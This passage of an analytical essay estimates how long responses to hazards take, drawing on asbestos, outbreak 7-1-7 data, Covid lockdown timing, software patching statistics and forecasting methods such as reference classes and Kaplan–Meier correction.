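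Hindsight also affects the date of the first warning. In 1898 Deane listed asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that harmed workers' health. Judging how much attention her warning deserved at the time would require knowing how many similar warnings inspectors gave in those years and how many proved right. Without that count, her report stands out mainly because of what people learned later.

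The delay is much shorter when measured from a later starting date. Britain's complete ban took effect 101 years after Deane's report, but 69 years after the 1930 study, 44 after Doll's lung-cancer study and 39 after the paper on mesothelioma. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* itself treats mesothelioma as an unknown danger before 1959. Nobody could have banned asbestos in 1900 to prevent mesothelioma, but strict dust control to prevent the lung disease already known then would also have prevented many of the cancers.

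For climate change, the length of the delay depends on which warning counts as the first. *Climate change*, by Grassl and Metz, dates the first credible warning to 1897, 95 years before governments signed the UN climate convention. But Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who made the early calculations, expected a warmer world to be more pleasant. The delay is 13 years if counted from 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by about 3°C.

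### How often were the alarms false?

A fair record would also include precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. The agency asked industry representatives for examples for the 2001 volume, but none of the suggestions held up. In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reported a longer search, covering 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the risk was not there. Only four cases met both conditions.

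| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would have created another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

The false alarms led to US labels describing saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, extra maize planting in 1971 to guard against a crop disease, limits on irradiated food, and a vaccination campaign against swine flu.

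The decision to launch the flu campaign depended on a judgement about response time. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain that resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic, and one died. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to some accounts, officials rejected the idea because distributing and injecting the doses would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. So President Ford decided in March to vaccinate the whole population.

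The swine flu pandemic that US officials feared in 1976 never came. They suspended the vaccination campaign in mid-December, after about 40 million vaccinations. By then they had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. Hansen and Tickner count the campaign as a false alarm but doubt that the decision to vaccinate was clearly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people a real pandemic could have killed. Reasonable decisions can have bad outcomes, so a late response isn't always the result of a bad decision.

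The count of four has drawn criticism. The review first appeared as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied that the review labelled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause or a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a fact. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the overall result.

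The share of cases that were false depends more on the unsettled cases than on whether four or, say, six are counted as false. Of the 32 cases that the review settled as real or false, four (12.5%) were false. Adding the 32 unsettled cases would lower that share to 6% if all of them proved real and raise it to 56% if all proved false.

The definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without regulation. British parents vaccinated fewer children after a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The list also depends on what critics happened to complain about, and it doesn't include the recombinant DNA rules, which some people would call a false alarm.

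Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers. Their count is good evidence that many of the critics' examples are weak, but it can't support that comparison, because neither group of cases was drawn from a full list of warnings. They also suggest that governments can quickly catch unnecessary rules, but two of their own four cases suggest otherwise. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not begin approving new uses of irradiation until the 1980s, and the saccharin labels lasted from 1977 to 2000.

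### Using the record for a new hazard

The average response time in the *Late lessons* cases is probably too long to use as an estimate for a new hazard, because the agency looked for failures. The OSHA average is probably too short, since GAO counted only finished standards and left out the years before OSHA began work. No existing data set gives the probability that a government will act within, say, five years of a warning. Estimating it would require a list of warnings compiled without hindsight, including false warnings, those that regulators handled promptly and those still unresolved.

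The record is more useful for estimating one stage of a known procedure. If a new danger would require an OSHA standard, seven years is a reasonable first guess for the time needed to write the standard, though the range should include 19. If a funding body already has authority over nearly everyone involved, as NIH almost did, two years may be enough. Much AI legislation relies on procedures with too few completed cases for this approach.

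The lag between a government's action and its effect depends mainly on the hazard, so past procedures are of little use in estimating it. BSE in British cattle began to decline about five years after the feed ban because infected cattle usually take about five years to fall ill. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years to develop after exposure to asbestos, so people who breathed the dust shortly before the 1999 ban may not fall ill until the late 2030s.

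## Disease outbreaks and software flaws, where response times are measured

Disease outbreaks and software flaws recur, whereas a country usually bans asbestos only once and so provides a single set of dates. Responders have recorded dates for well over a thousand outbreaks and hundreds of millions of software repairs. Those records show how long individual stages of a response take and which stages most often run late.

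### The 7-1-7 target

Many countries time their outbreak responses against the *7-1-7 target*, which allows 7 days to detect a new outbreak, 1 day to notify the authority responsible for acting on it, and 7 days to complete the early response. Each clock starts when the one before it stops:

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the outbreak emerges | someone first records it | 7 days |
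| Notification | someone first records it | the responsible health authority receives a report | 1 day |
| Early response | the authority receives the report | the last necessary early action is complete | 7 days |

The first date, when the outbreak emerged, is the hardest to establish. If a disease is new to an area, the outbreak is counted as emerging when the first known patient develops symptoms. If the disease is always present, it is counted as emerging when cases rise above a level that officials set in advance. Investigators often trace the first patient weeks later. If they find an even earlier one, the measured detection time gets longer, even though the date of detection hasn't changed.

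The early actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients, informing the public and beginning countermeasures such as vaccination. A country completes the last action once it starts vaccinating, even if few people have had a dose.

Detection and notification together roughly correspond to the recognition lag, and the early response covers both time-to-decision and time-to-action. The target leaves out the effect lag. A country that barely meets all three limits takes 15 days, and an outbreak that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in that time.

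The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) analyses 148 outbreaks in countries that work with the Alliance, which promotes the 7-1-7 target. The detection target was met in 62% of outbreaks, the notification target in 75% and the response target in 47%. About 28% met all three.

These percentages help show where faster work would matter most. If every response had finished on time and nothing else had changed, between 37% and 62% of the outbreaks would have met the full target. The range is wide because the percentages don't show how many outbreaks met both of the first two targets. Perfecting detection alone or notification alone could not have raised the share meeting the full target above 47%, because the response would still have been late in the other 53%.

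But an outbreak that a country detects on day 8 counts the same as one it detects on day 80, so the percentages can't show which stage caused the most delay. They also leave out outbreaks that nobody detected, which probably makes detection look better than it is.

### What holds up an outbreak response

The Alliance also collected the reasons for delay. Countries reported 505 bottlenecks, or more than three per outbreak, and 227 of them (45%) occurred during the early response. The most common bottleneck was a lack of resources for the response, which was reported in 30% of outbreaks. Health workers failed to suspect the disease in 28%, and laboratory confirmation caused delays in 27%.

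Countries met the full target in 42% of outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola, but in only 21% of cholera outbreaks. The Alliance suggests that haemorrhagic fevers had attracted more attention, money and preparation. Cholera outbreaks were seven times as likely as others to face logistics delays.

Responses to cholera don't have to be slow, though. In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met the full target, compared with 33% of outbreaks of mpox and unfamiliar hazards, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). The Zambian study covered only 35 outbreaks, so the percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that a country's preparation for a disease can matter more than the disease itself.

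The other four studies cover Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan and Thailand. Together the five include almost 1,700 outbreaks, but 1,415 were in Thailand, so a combined average would mostly reflect Thailand. Even there, results varied widely. For diseases Thailand classes as dangerous, officials met the notification target 95% of the time and the response target 99%, but they never met the full target for an outbreak in a hotel.

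In four of the five countries, a common cause of delay was that patients waited before seeking care. This delay occurs before a clinic can record a case, so a health ministry can't remove it by speeding up its own procedures. In Liberia and South Sudan, the response was also short of resources.

The Alliance concludes that countries that study their own responses get better at them. This is plausible, but the studies provide limited evidence for it. For example, Liberia adopted the target in September 2023 and its study begins in January 2024, so the study includes no outbreaks from before the target for comparison.

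### The cost of one week in England

The 7-1-7 figures show how often countries were late but not how many people died because of the delays. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, published such an estimate for England's first wave in November 2025, in its report on how the UK's four governments had made their decisions. *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, by the inquiry's chair, Hallett, cites evidence that if the lockdown of 23 March 2020 had begun a week earlier, deaths in England up to 1 July would have been 48% lower, a reduction of about 23,000.

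The estimate comes from modelling, in which researchers typically simulate the recorded epidemic, then rerun the simulation with an earlier lockdown. If locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by 48%, the delay multiplied them by 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which roughly implies that infections were doubling in a little over seven days. If they had still been doubling every three days, the delay would have multiplied deaths by about five, and the earlier lockdown would have prevented 80% of them.

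So the estimate doesn't seem to be based on the virus spreading unchecked in the final week. That makes sense, because on 16 March the government had advised people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others.

The figure is still open to several objections. If voluntary changes in behaviour would soon have brought infections down anyway, the legal order saved fewer lives and its date mattered less. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the order. People might also have followed it less closely a week earlier, when fewer had died. Hallett thinks the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the advice of 16 March had come sooner.

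The count also stops on 1 July. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity in the autumn, so some of those 23,000 might have died in a later wave. Others would have survived until vaccination began in December. The estimate leaves out the harm from lockdown, including lost schooling and late diagnoses of other illnesses. An earlier lockdown might have increased that harm, or reduced it by ending sooner.

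The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* rejects some critics' view that the lockdown itself was wrong, because the governments had clear advice that deaths would otherwise reach an unacceptable level. It criticises the governments for having left themselves no other choice.

The summary also helps separate the stages of the delay. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. A lockdown one week earlier would have begun on 16 March, so the four governments would have had three days to decide on it and put it in place. None of them had a plan for one, and Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". To gain that week, they would probably have needed to recognise the danger earlier or prepare for a lockdown before they knew they would need it.

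In the autumn, recognition was no longer the main problem, because scientists had predicted a second wave and testing had improved. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" lockdown did not start until 23 October. Better testing could have shortened the delay in the spring, but it would have done little to shorten this 18-day delay.

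### How attackers' average time can be negative

In software security, the harm comes from attackers, who are also trying to act quickly. When a software company learns of a dangerous flaw, it writes a *patch*, a correction that its customers must install. Attackers try to exploit the flaw before customers install the patch. A flaw that attackers exploit before any patch exists is called a *zero-day*.

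Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates the mean *time to exploit*, the time from a patch's release to the first known attack using the flaw. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a mean of minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, before the patch.

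An attack that comes before the patch has a negative time, and enough of these make the mean negative. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 30 days before their patches, a fourth 10 days after and a fifth 60 days after. The mean is minus 4 days, even though two of the five attacks came after the patch. A few very late attacks can change the mean a great deal. Without the fifth flaw, it would be minus 20 days.

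Such attacks may explain much of the older, higher figure. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, found that attackers had exploited most of them before a patch existed. But attackers first exploited a few of the others many years after the patch came out. In a sample of 60, one flaw first exploited eight years after its patch raises the mean by about 49 days.

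The share of patched flaws exploited soon after the patch changed much less. In the 2018–19 sample, 42% of the flaws were first exploited after a patch and 12% within a week of it, so attackers exploited about 29% of the patched flaws within a week. The share was also 29% in 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Within a month, attackers had exploited about 64% of the patched flaws in the earlier sample and 56% in 2023. The samples contain only about 25 and 41 patched flaws, so the difference could be chance, but they don't show attackers exploiting newly patched flaws much faster.

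Zero-days, flaws attacked before a patch is available, rose from 61–62% of exploited flaws in the years before 2023 to 70% in 2023, and very late first attacks became rarer. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* notes that better detection may explain part of the rise in zero-days. If investigators used to miss attacks that came before the patch, the average times to first attack for earlier years were too high.

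The spread of times is more useful to a defender than the mean. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. They exploited 42% of those on the day the flaw became public, half within 2 days and 75% within 28 days. An organisation that patches everything within four weeks would still patch most exploited flaws after the first attack, and much of its work would go into flaws that attackers never use.

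### Why subtracting the two averages misleads

The best-known figures on how defenders respond to software flaws come from the annual data breach report by Verizon, an American telecommunications company. The 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations and uses CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The median time from detecting one of these flaws to fully patching it rose from 32 to 43 days, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

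It is tempting to subtract minus 7 from 43 and conclude that a typical organisation is exposed to attack for 50 days. But the two figures have different starting points, different endpoints and different kinds of average:

| Figure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's time to exploit, 2025 | the software company releases a patch | attackers first use the flaw anywhere | mean, −7 days |
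| Verizon's time to patch, 2026 report | defenders detect the flaw | they have fully patched it | median, 43 days |

They also cover different sets of flaws. Verizon counts flaws in the CISA catalogue, and CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it. These can include older flaws that attackers began exploiting years after the patch.

A more basic problem is that each organisation has its own window for patching, which closes when attackers reach it, not when the first attack happens elsewhere. Suppose that attackers break into 0.2% of the remaining unpatched organisations each day after a patch appears (an invented rate). An organisation that patches after 43 days then has about an 8% chance of a break-in before it patches, compared with 0.6% for one that patches after 3 days. The faster one avoids most of the risk, even though both patch after the first attack.

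An organisation cannot estimate its own chance of being late from either average, because it would need to know how quickly attackers reach similar organisations after each kind of flaw becomes public.

Even measurements of defenders alone can differ several-fold. A 2024 analysis by the security company Bitsight found a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the same CISA catalogue, according to The Record. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a median of 9 days from detection to repair in data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. One likely reason for the gap between those 9 days and Verizon's 43 is that Qualys counts each instance of a flaw separately, whereas Verizon's figure is for fully patching a flaw. If a company has the same flaw on 100 computers, it might fix the fiftieth on day 9 and the last on day 43.

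### A steady pace and a growing backlog

The Qualys data also show that patching got worse in 2025. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, compared with 27% the year before. The likely reason is that the number of instances linked to the catalogue rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year. The nine-day median stayed about the same, and organisations fixed more instances than in any earlier year.

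A typical repair therefore took no longer, but more instances were waiting to be fixed. An organisation that tracked only the median repair time might miss the change, while tracking only the backlog might lead it to blame its technicians for slowing down.

Some organisations shorten the delay by patching a flaw before CISA lists it if they expect attackers to use it. They fixed 30% more instances this way in 2025 than in 2024, but the total number of instances grew faster, so the share fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

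Abbasi argues that no incremental investment in staff, tools or procedures can close the gap and that organisations need automated repair. Qualys sells such systems. Verizon's report suggests that the data may show a "speed of light", a limit on how fast people can patch. That conclusion seems too strong, because organisations became faster in both 2023 and 2024, and the one bad year followed a large jump in workload. The data support a narrower claim, that organisations can't meet a shorter deadline for every flaw unless they have fewer flaws to fix urgently or much more capacity.

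### The three-day deadline

In June 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Its directive, "Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk", replaced a rule that usually allowed two weeks for listed flaws, or six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). Officials said AI was helping attackers find and use flaws faster. CISA (2026) wrote that AI might further reduce the time between a patch and an attack.

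For each flaw, agencies must determine whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it would give them total control. If all four are true, the agency has three calendar days to fix the system, disable it or disconnect it from the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Agencies have two weeks or two months to deal with less serious flaws, and can leave the least serious until the next system upgrade.

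Disconnecting a system is like grounding an aircraft. It can stop new attacks from outside before a patch exists, but the agency loses the use of the system in the meantime.

The directive saves time mainly by reducing the number of urgent repairs. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Both could be right, since 1% of a very large number of flaws may be too many for a small team to fix in three days.

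*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It points out that a three-day deadline assumes that a patch or other protection already exists. The guidance also doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet listed. In those cases, the slow stage comes before the three-day period begins.

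Patching quickly doesn't remove an attacker who has already broken in, so an agency could meet the three-day deadline and still have an intruder in its network months later. The directive therefore requires agencies to check for signs of intrusion when they fix the most dangerous flaws. These signs can be hard to find. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases.

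### Do agencies meet their deadlines?

No full record of compliance with the new directive exists yet. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to begin following its timelines, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services. CISA has already set deadlines of a few days in individual cases, though these don't show how quickly agencies acted. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, reports one such order about PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

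The earlier directive, from 2021, provides some evidence that deadlines help. By 2023 the share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies, CISA officials said. SecurityWeek reports a fall of 31% among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which could use the catalogue but did not have to follow the directive. The difference suggests that a binding deadline achieved more than the catalogue alone. But federal agencies may have had more money, or more old flaws that were easy to clear. The figures also come from the agency that wrote the rule.

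CISA achieved this without punishing agencies that missed their deadlines. It required agencies to report which listed flaws remained open, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. It is less certain that reporting is enough for a three-day deadline. In *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Mascellino (2026) quotes a security executive asking who will check agencies' risk assessments after deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

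### Finding the slow stage

For software, the slowest stage depends on who finds the flaw first. When a flaw becomes public before attackers use it, the software company usually releases a patch quickly. In the 2018–19 sample, companies released 59% of patches on the day of disclosure, and the average wait was about nine days. Most of the remaining delay is in installing the patch, which a three-day deadline can shorten. When attackers find the flaw first, the early victims have no patch to install. Faster installation helps only those whom attackers haven't yet reached, so protecting the early victims requires finding flaws sooner or limiting what an intruder can do.

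Timing the stages is more complicated when several run at once. The 7-1-7 Alliance notes that some early actions in an outbreak provide information that others need. Suppose a laboratory takes four days to identify a disease, and health workers then need three days to begin vaccinating. Meanwhile, a separate team takes five days to start informing the public, so the whole response takes seven days. Cutting the laboratory work to two days would shorten the response by two days, but cutting only the public information work, even to one day, would not shorten it at all. Forecasting another response from such records therefore requires knowing which actions had to wait for others, as well as how long each one took.

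## How to estimate a response time

Few technological dangers have records as detailed as those for outbreaks and software flaws. An estimate of the response time for a new danger may therefore have to rely mostly on the judgement of the people involved, and experiments show that people tend to fail to account for delays.

### Why intuition is a poor guide

Sterman and Booth Sweeney gave 212 graduate students at MIT a short description, from a report by the UN's climate panel, of how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. The students saw a scenario in which the concentration rises gradually to 400 parts per million and levels off by 2100. They then sketched how fast natural processes would remove the gas and what emissions would produce the scenario.

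Emissions at the time were about double removals. The concentration can level off only when the two are equal, so emissions had to fall until they matched removals. But 84% of the students drew paths that broke the rules of accumulation. Nearly two-thirds thought the concentration could stay flat while emissions remained above removals. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

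The mistaken belief that the build-up stops as soon as emissions stop growing makes waiting look safe, because it leaves out most of the effect lag. Sterman and Booth Sweeney had earlier found in *Cloudy skies* that many students also expected temperatures to respond to emissions immediately. Unfamiliarity with the climate probably isn't the whole explanation, since Cronin and colleagues found that highly educated people often misjudge much simpler systems. These mistakes may lead people to favour delay, but that is still an inference, because someone who draws the wrong graph may support early action for other reasons.

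People also underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work ran late. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. On average they predicted 34 days and took 55.5, and only 30% finished by the date they gave. The study also asked when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could. Fewer than half had finished even by that date, so a planner's worst case isn't a safe upper limit.

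In another of their studies, students were on average 74% sure that they would finish a piece of coursework on time, but only 37% did. When students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% about past experience and 3% about what might go wrong. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experience to the forecast. Asking an outsider is a less reliable remedy, because observers overestimated how long other people would take.

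A government's response to a dangerous technology is a much larger task than a thesis, so the error may differ in size, but it is probably in the same direction. *Backward planning* cites studies that found the same bias in tasks at work, and the Sydney Opera House opened ten years late. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large projects may also deliberately understate the time to win approval.

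### Starting from past cases

The usual remedy is *reference class forecasting*. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes it as finding a group of similar past projects, working out the distribution of their outcomes and placing the new project within it. For a response to a danger, the whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the events that start and stop the clock.
2. Split the response into stages.
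3. Find comparable past cases for each stage, including cases that never finished.
4. Adjust for known differences.
5. State a range, with probabilities.
6. Test the estimate with an exercise.
7. Update it as time passes.

GAO found that the 58 finished OSHA standards took an average of 93 months from the first public sign of work to the final rule, including 39 months from the proposed rule to the final rule. For a new workplace danger that needs a standard, counting only from the proposal would therefore leave out 54 months, more than half of the total. Neither figure includes the time employers need to comply or the effect lag.

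The choice of comparable cases matters as much as the starting event. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that Jason and Susan Yackee analysed 14,495 rules from all federal agencies and found that most went from proposal to final rule in well under two years. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days, excluding lawsuits.

| Cases | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time |
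|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's significant standards | OSHA first signals publicly that it is working on one | OSHA publishes the final rule | 93 months on average |
| The same standards | OSHA publishes a proposal | OSHA publishes the final rule | 39 months on average |
| Rules from all federal agencies (Yackee and Yackee) | an agency publishes a proposal | the agency publishes the final rule | well under 24 months for most |
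| US federal rules (Cato) | a proposed rule first appears in the government's agenda of planned rules | the agency publishes the final rule | 13 months (median) |

Most federal rules are less important than a response to a catastrophic danger. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to a related paper by the Yackees, argues that we can learn nothing from ordinary rules about economically significant ones, which take many years in every study of them. The OSHA figures are a better starting point for a rule that would impose large costs on an industry, even though they come from far fewer cases.

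### Adding up the stages

Splitting a response into stages makes forgotten steps easier to notice. According to an account from Colby College, Forsyth and Burt found in a 2008 study that people underestimated the time a task would take by less when they estimated each part separately and added up the results.

The sum can still be too low, because the median time for a whole response can be longer than the sum of the medians for its stages. Suppose a response has three stages, and each independently takes 6 months with probability 60% or 18 months with probability 40%. The median for each stage is 6 months, so the medians add up to 18 months. But the response takes 18 months only if all three stages take 6 months, which happens 22% of the time. The median for the whole response is 30 months.

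Averages can be added, unlike medians, so if each stage takes 10.8 months on average, the whole response takes 32.4 months on average. An analyst who has only medians needs the full distributions, or at least a simulation that draws a time for each stage and sums them, thousands of times. The simulation should also allow for shared causes of delay, such as an election or a lawsuit that can hold up every stage, because they make very long responses more common than independent draws suggest.

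### Adjustments, ranges and updates

Congress or the courts set time frames for 9 of the 58 OSHA standards, and those took 55 months on average. By subtraction, the other 49 took about 100 months. A deadline alone would probably save less time than that, because at least three of the nine standards were also exempt from some of the normal procedures, and Congress may set deadlines for the rules that are easiest to finish. Still, deadlines do seem to affect when people finish. In research by Buehler and colleagues, students whose deadlines were on average 13 days away predicted that they would need 6 days and took 11.

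The estimate can also be adjusted for a different agency. OSHA takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, so 93 months at OSHA would correspond to about 62 months at the EPA.

An analyst who adds a few months to an estimate for every procedure could be adjusting in the wrong direction. Officials and other experts told GAO that extra procedures had slowed OSHA down, but across all agencies, the Yackees found that rules that had to pass a White House review generally finished sooner than others, after they controlled for budgets, deadlines and other factors. Review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that were already taking unusually long. One possible reason reviewed rules generally finished sooner is that agencies give them more attention.

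*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* recommends moving the officials' own forecast towards the average of the past cases and widening its range towards theirs. Suppose officials expect a standard to take 3 years, compared with the OSHA average of 7.75. If their forecasts have been only moderately informative, an analyst might keep 40% of the forecast's difference from the average, which gives 5.9 years. But if officials typically said 3 years for past standards too, this forecast is no shorter than usual and the estimate should stay at 7.75. The students' predictions had the same weakness, in that about 70% were too short even though students who expected to take longer generally did.

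The range can come directly from the past cases. In GAO's list, the middle half of the standards took between about 4 and 11 years, and one in ten took nearly 14 years or more. Reporting only "about eight years" leaves out the slow cases, which account for much of the chance of a late response.

Once a response is under way, the estimate needs to be updated using only the past cases that took longer than the time already elapsed. The median OSHA standard took 7.8 years, but among the 37 that took longer than 5 years, the median was 9.3. If a new standard is still unfinished after 5 years, the best estimate is therefore a further 4.3 years, not the 2.8 years found by subtracting 5 from the overall median.

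### Past cases, experts and drills

Past cases aren't always available, and an analyst can also ask experts or run a drill. The three methods measure different things:

| Method | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | how long similar responses took | the cases are few, badly chosen or out of date |
| Expert judgement | what informed people expect | the experts share a bias, or gain from a particular answer |
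| Drills | how quickly people carry out steps they know about | the delay comes from disagreement, lawsuits or steps that nobody rehearsed |

Expert judgement is most useful for a stage that nobody has gone through before, such as withdrawing a widely used AI model from every customer. Experts should give probabilities for several dates instead of a single date, and they should look at past cases first, because doing so removed the students' bias. Experts can still err in either direction, and most forecasters of AI progress have lately underestimated it.

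Drills give the best evidence about time-to-action but the worst about time-to-decision. Officials can rehearse sending a shutdown order and time how long operators take to comply, much as nuclear engineers time crews in simulated accidents, but they can't rehearse a legislature's disagreement over whether to send it. Participants also know it is a drill and often have the right staff in the room, so a drill time is closer to a minimum than to a typical value. Even a drill with inaccurate timings is worth running if it shows that nobody has the legal power to give the order, because the estimate must then include another stage.

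If the methods give different estimates, the analyst should find out why before averaging them. Officials who expect to turn a proposal into a rule in 12 months, when the average has been 39, should be able to name the steps they will shorten or skip.

### Cases that have not finished

A list of past responses usually leaves out those still under way, which tend to be the slow ones. Buehler and colleagues had to leave four students out of the 55.5-day average because they still hadn't submitted a thesis two semesters after the survey. Counting each student at 240 days, roughly two semesters, would raise the average to about 75 days, and the true average would be higher still.

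Suppose there are five hazards, and governments regulated three of them 3, 7 and 12 years after the first warning. The other two are still unregulated after 10 and 20 years. The median for the three regulated hazards is 7 years, but the median for all five must be longer, because only two of the five had been regulated by year 7.

Treating the unfinished cases as if they ended today doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that governments will regulate both remaining hazards immediately. It gives response times of 3, 7, 10, 12 and 20, with a median of 10.

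Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use the *Kaplan–Meier method*, which counts each case for as long as they observed it. Whenever a case finishes, the analyst multiplies the running product by the share of cases under observation that did not finish at that time.

| Years since warning | Cases still under observation | What happens | Calculation | Estimated share still unregulated |
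|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | regulation | 4/5 | 80% |
| 7 | 4 | regulation | 80% × 3/4 | 60% |
| 10 | 3 | observation ends | no change | 60% |
| 12 | 2 | regulation | 60% × 1/2 | 30% |
| 20 | 1 | observation ends | no change | 30% |

The median is 12 years, the first time at which the share of hazards still unregulated falls to half or less. The hazard that has gone 10 years without regulation affects this estimate even though nobody knows when it will be regulated. At year 10, it and the two other remaining hazards each represent 20% of the total. When observation of it ends, the method divides its 20% equally between the other two, so each then represents 30%.

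The difference could easily change a decision. If the window is 10 years, the estimated chance of being late is 33% from the finished cases alone and 60% after the correction.

Five cases are too few to estimate the response time for a new hazard precisely, but the correction is reliable for these five. No matter when governments regulate the two remaining hazards, the median for the whole group will be between 10 and 12 years. The method can't estimate the average or how long the slowest responses take, because it gives no information about the remaining 30% after year 20.

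It also assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as others that have waited as long. This assumption fails if officials have quietly given up on the case. GAO notes that OSHA can stop work on a standard without announcing it, so some of the slowest cases may not appear on any list.

The size of the correction depends on what share of the cases is missing. In 2012, OSHA was still working on standards for silica (after 15 years), beryllium (12 years) and walking surfaces (9 years). Adding those three to the 58 finished standards raises the median only from 7.8 to 7.9 years. An analyst can nearly ignore three unfinished cases among sixty, but two among five change the estimate substantially.

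### Which uncertainty matters most

Each duration in the estimate is uncertain, but only some of that uncertainty affects the decision. An analyst can find out which durations matter by varying one at a time across its range, holding the others at their best estimates, and checking whether the decision changes.

In the invented example from the start, the window is 36 months, and a government needs 10 months to decide, 12 to bring a rule into force and 6 for the rule to work. If the government first waits 4 months for a scientific study, then on the best estimates the response finishes in month 32, which is in time.

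| What varies | Range (months) | When the response finishes | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-decision | 6 to 20 | month 28 to 42 | not at the slow end |
| Time-to-action | 9 to 15 | month 29 to 35 | yes, throughout |
| Effect lag | 3 to 9 | month 29 to 35 | yes, throughout |
| Window | 30 to 60 | month 32 | not if the window is at its shortest |

More research on the effect lag alone wouldn't change the decision, so the government should study the time-to-decision and the window first. The width of a range is a poor guide to its importance. For example, most of the uncertainty about the window lies above 36 months, where it doesn't affect whether a 4-month wait is safe.

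The two main uncertainties, the length of the window and the time to decide, call for different remedies. If the window turns out to be 30 months, starting now is enough, because the response finishes in month 28. If the decision takes 20 months, a response started now finishes too late, in month 38, so the government would also need a faster measure or a faster way to decide.

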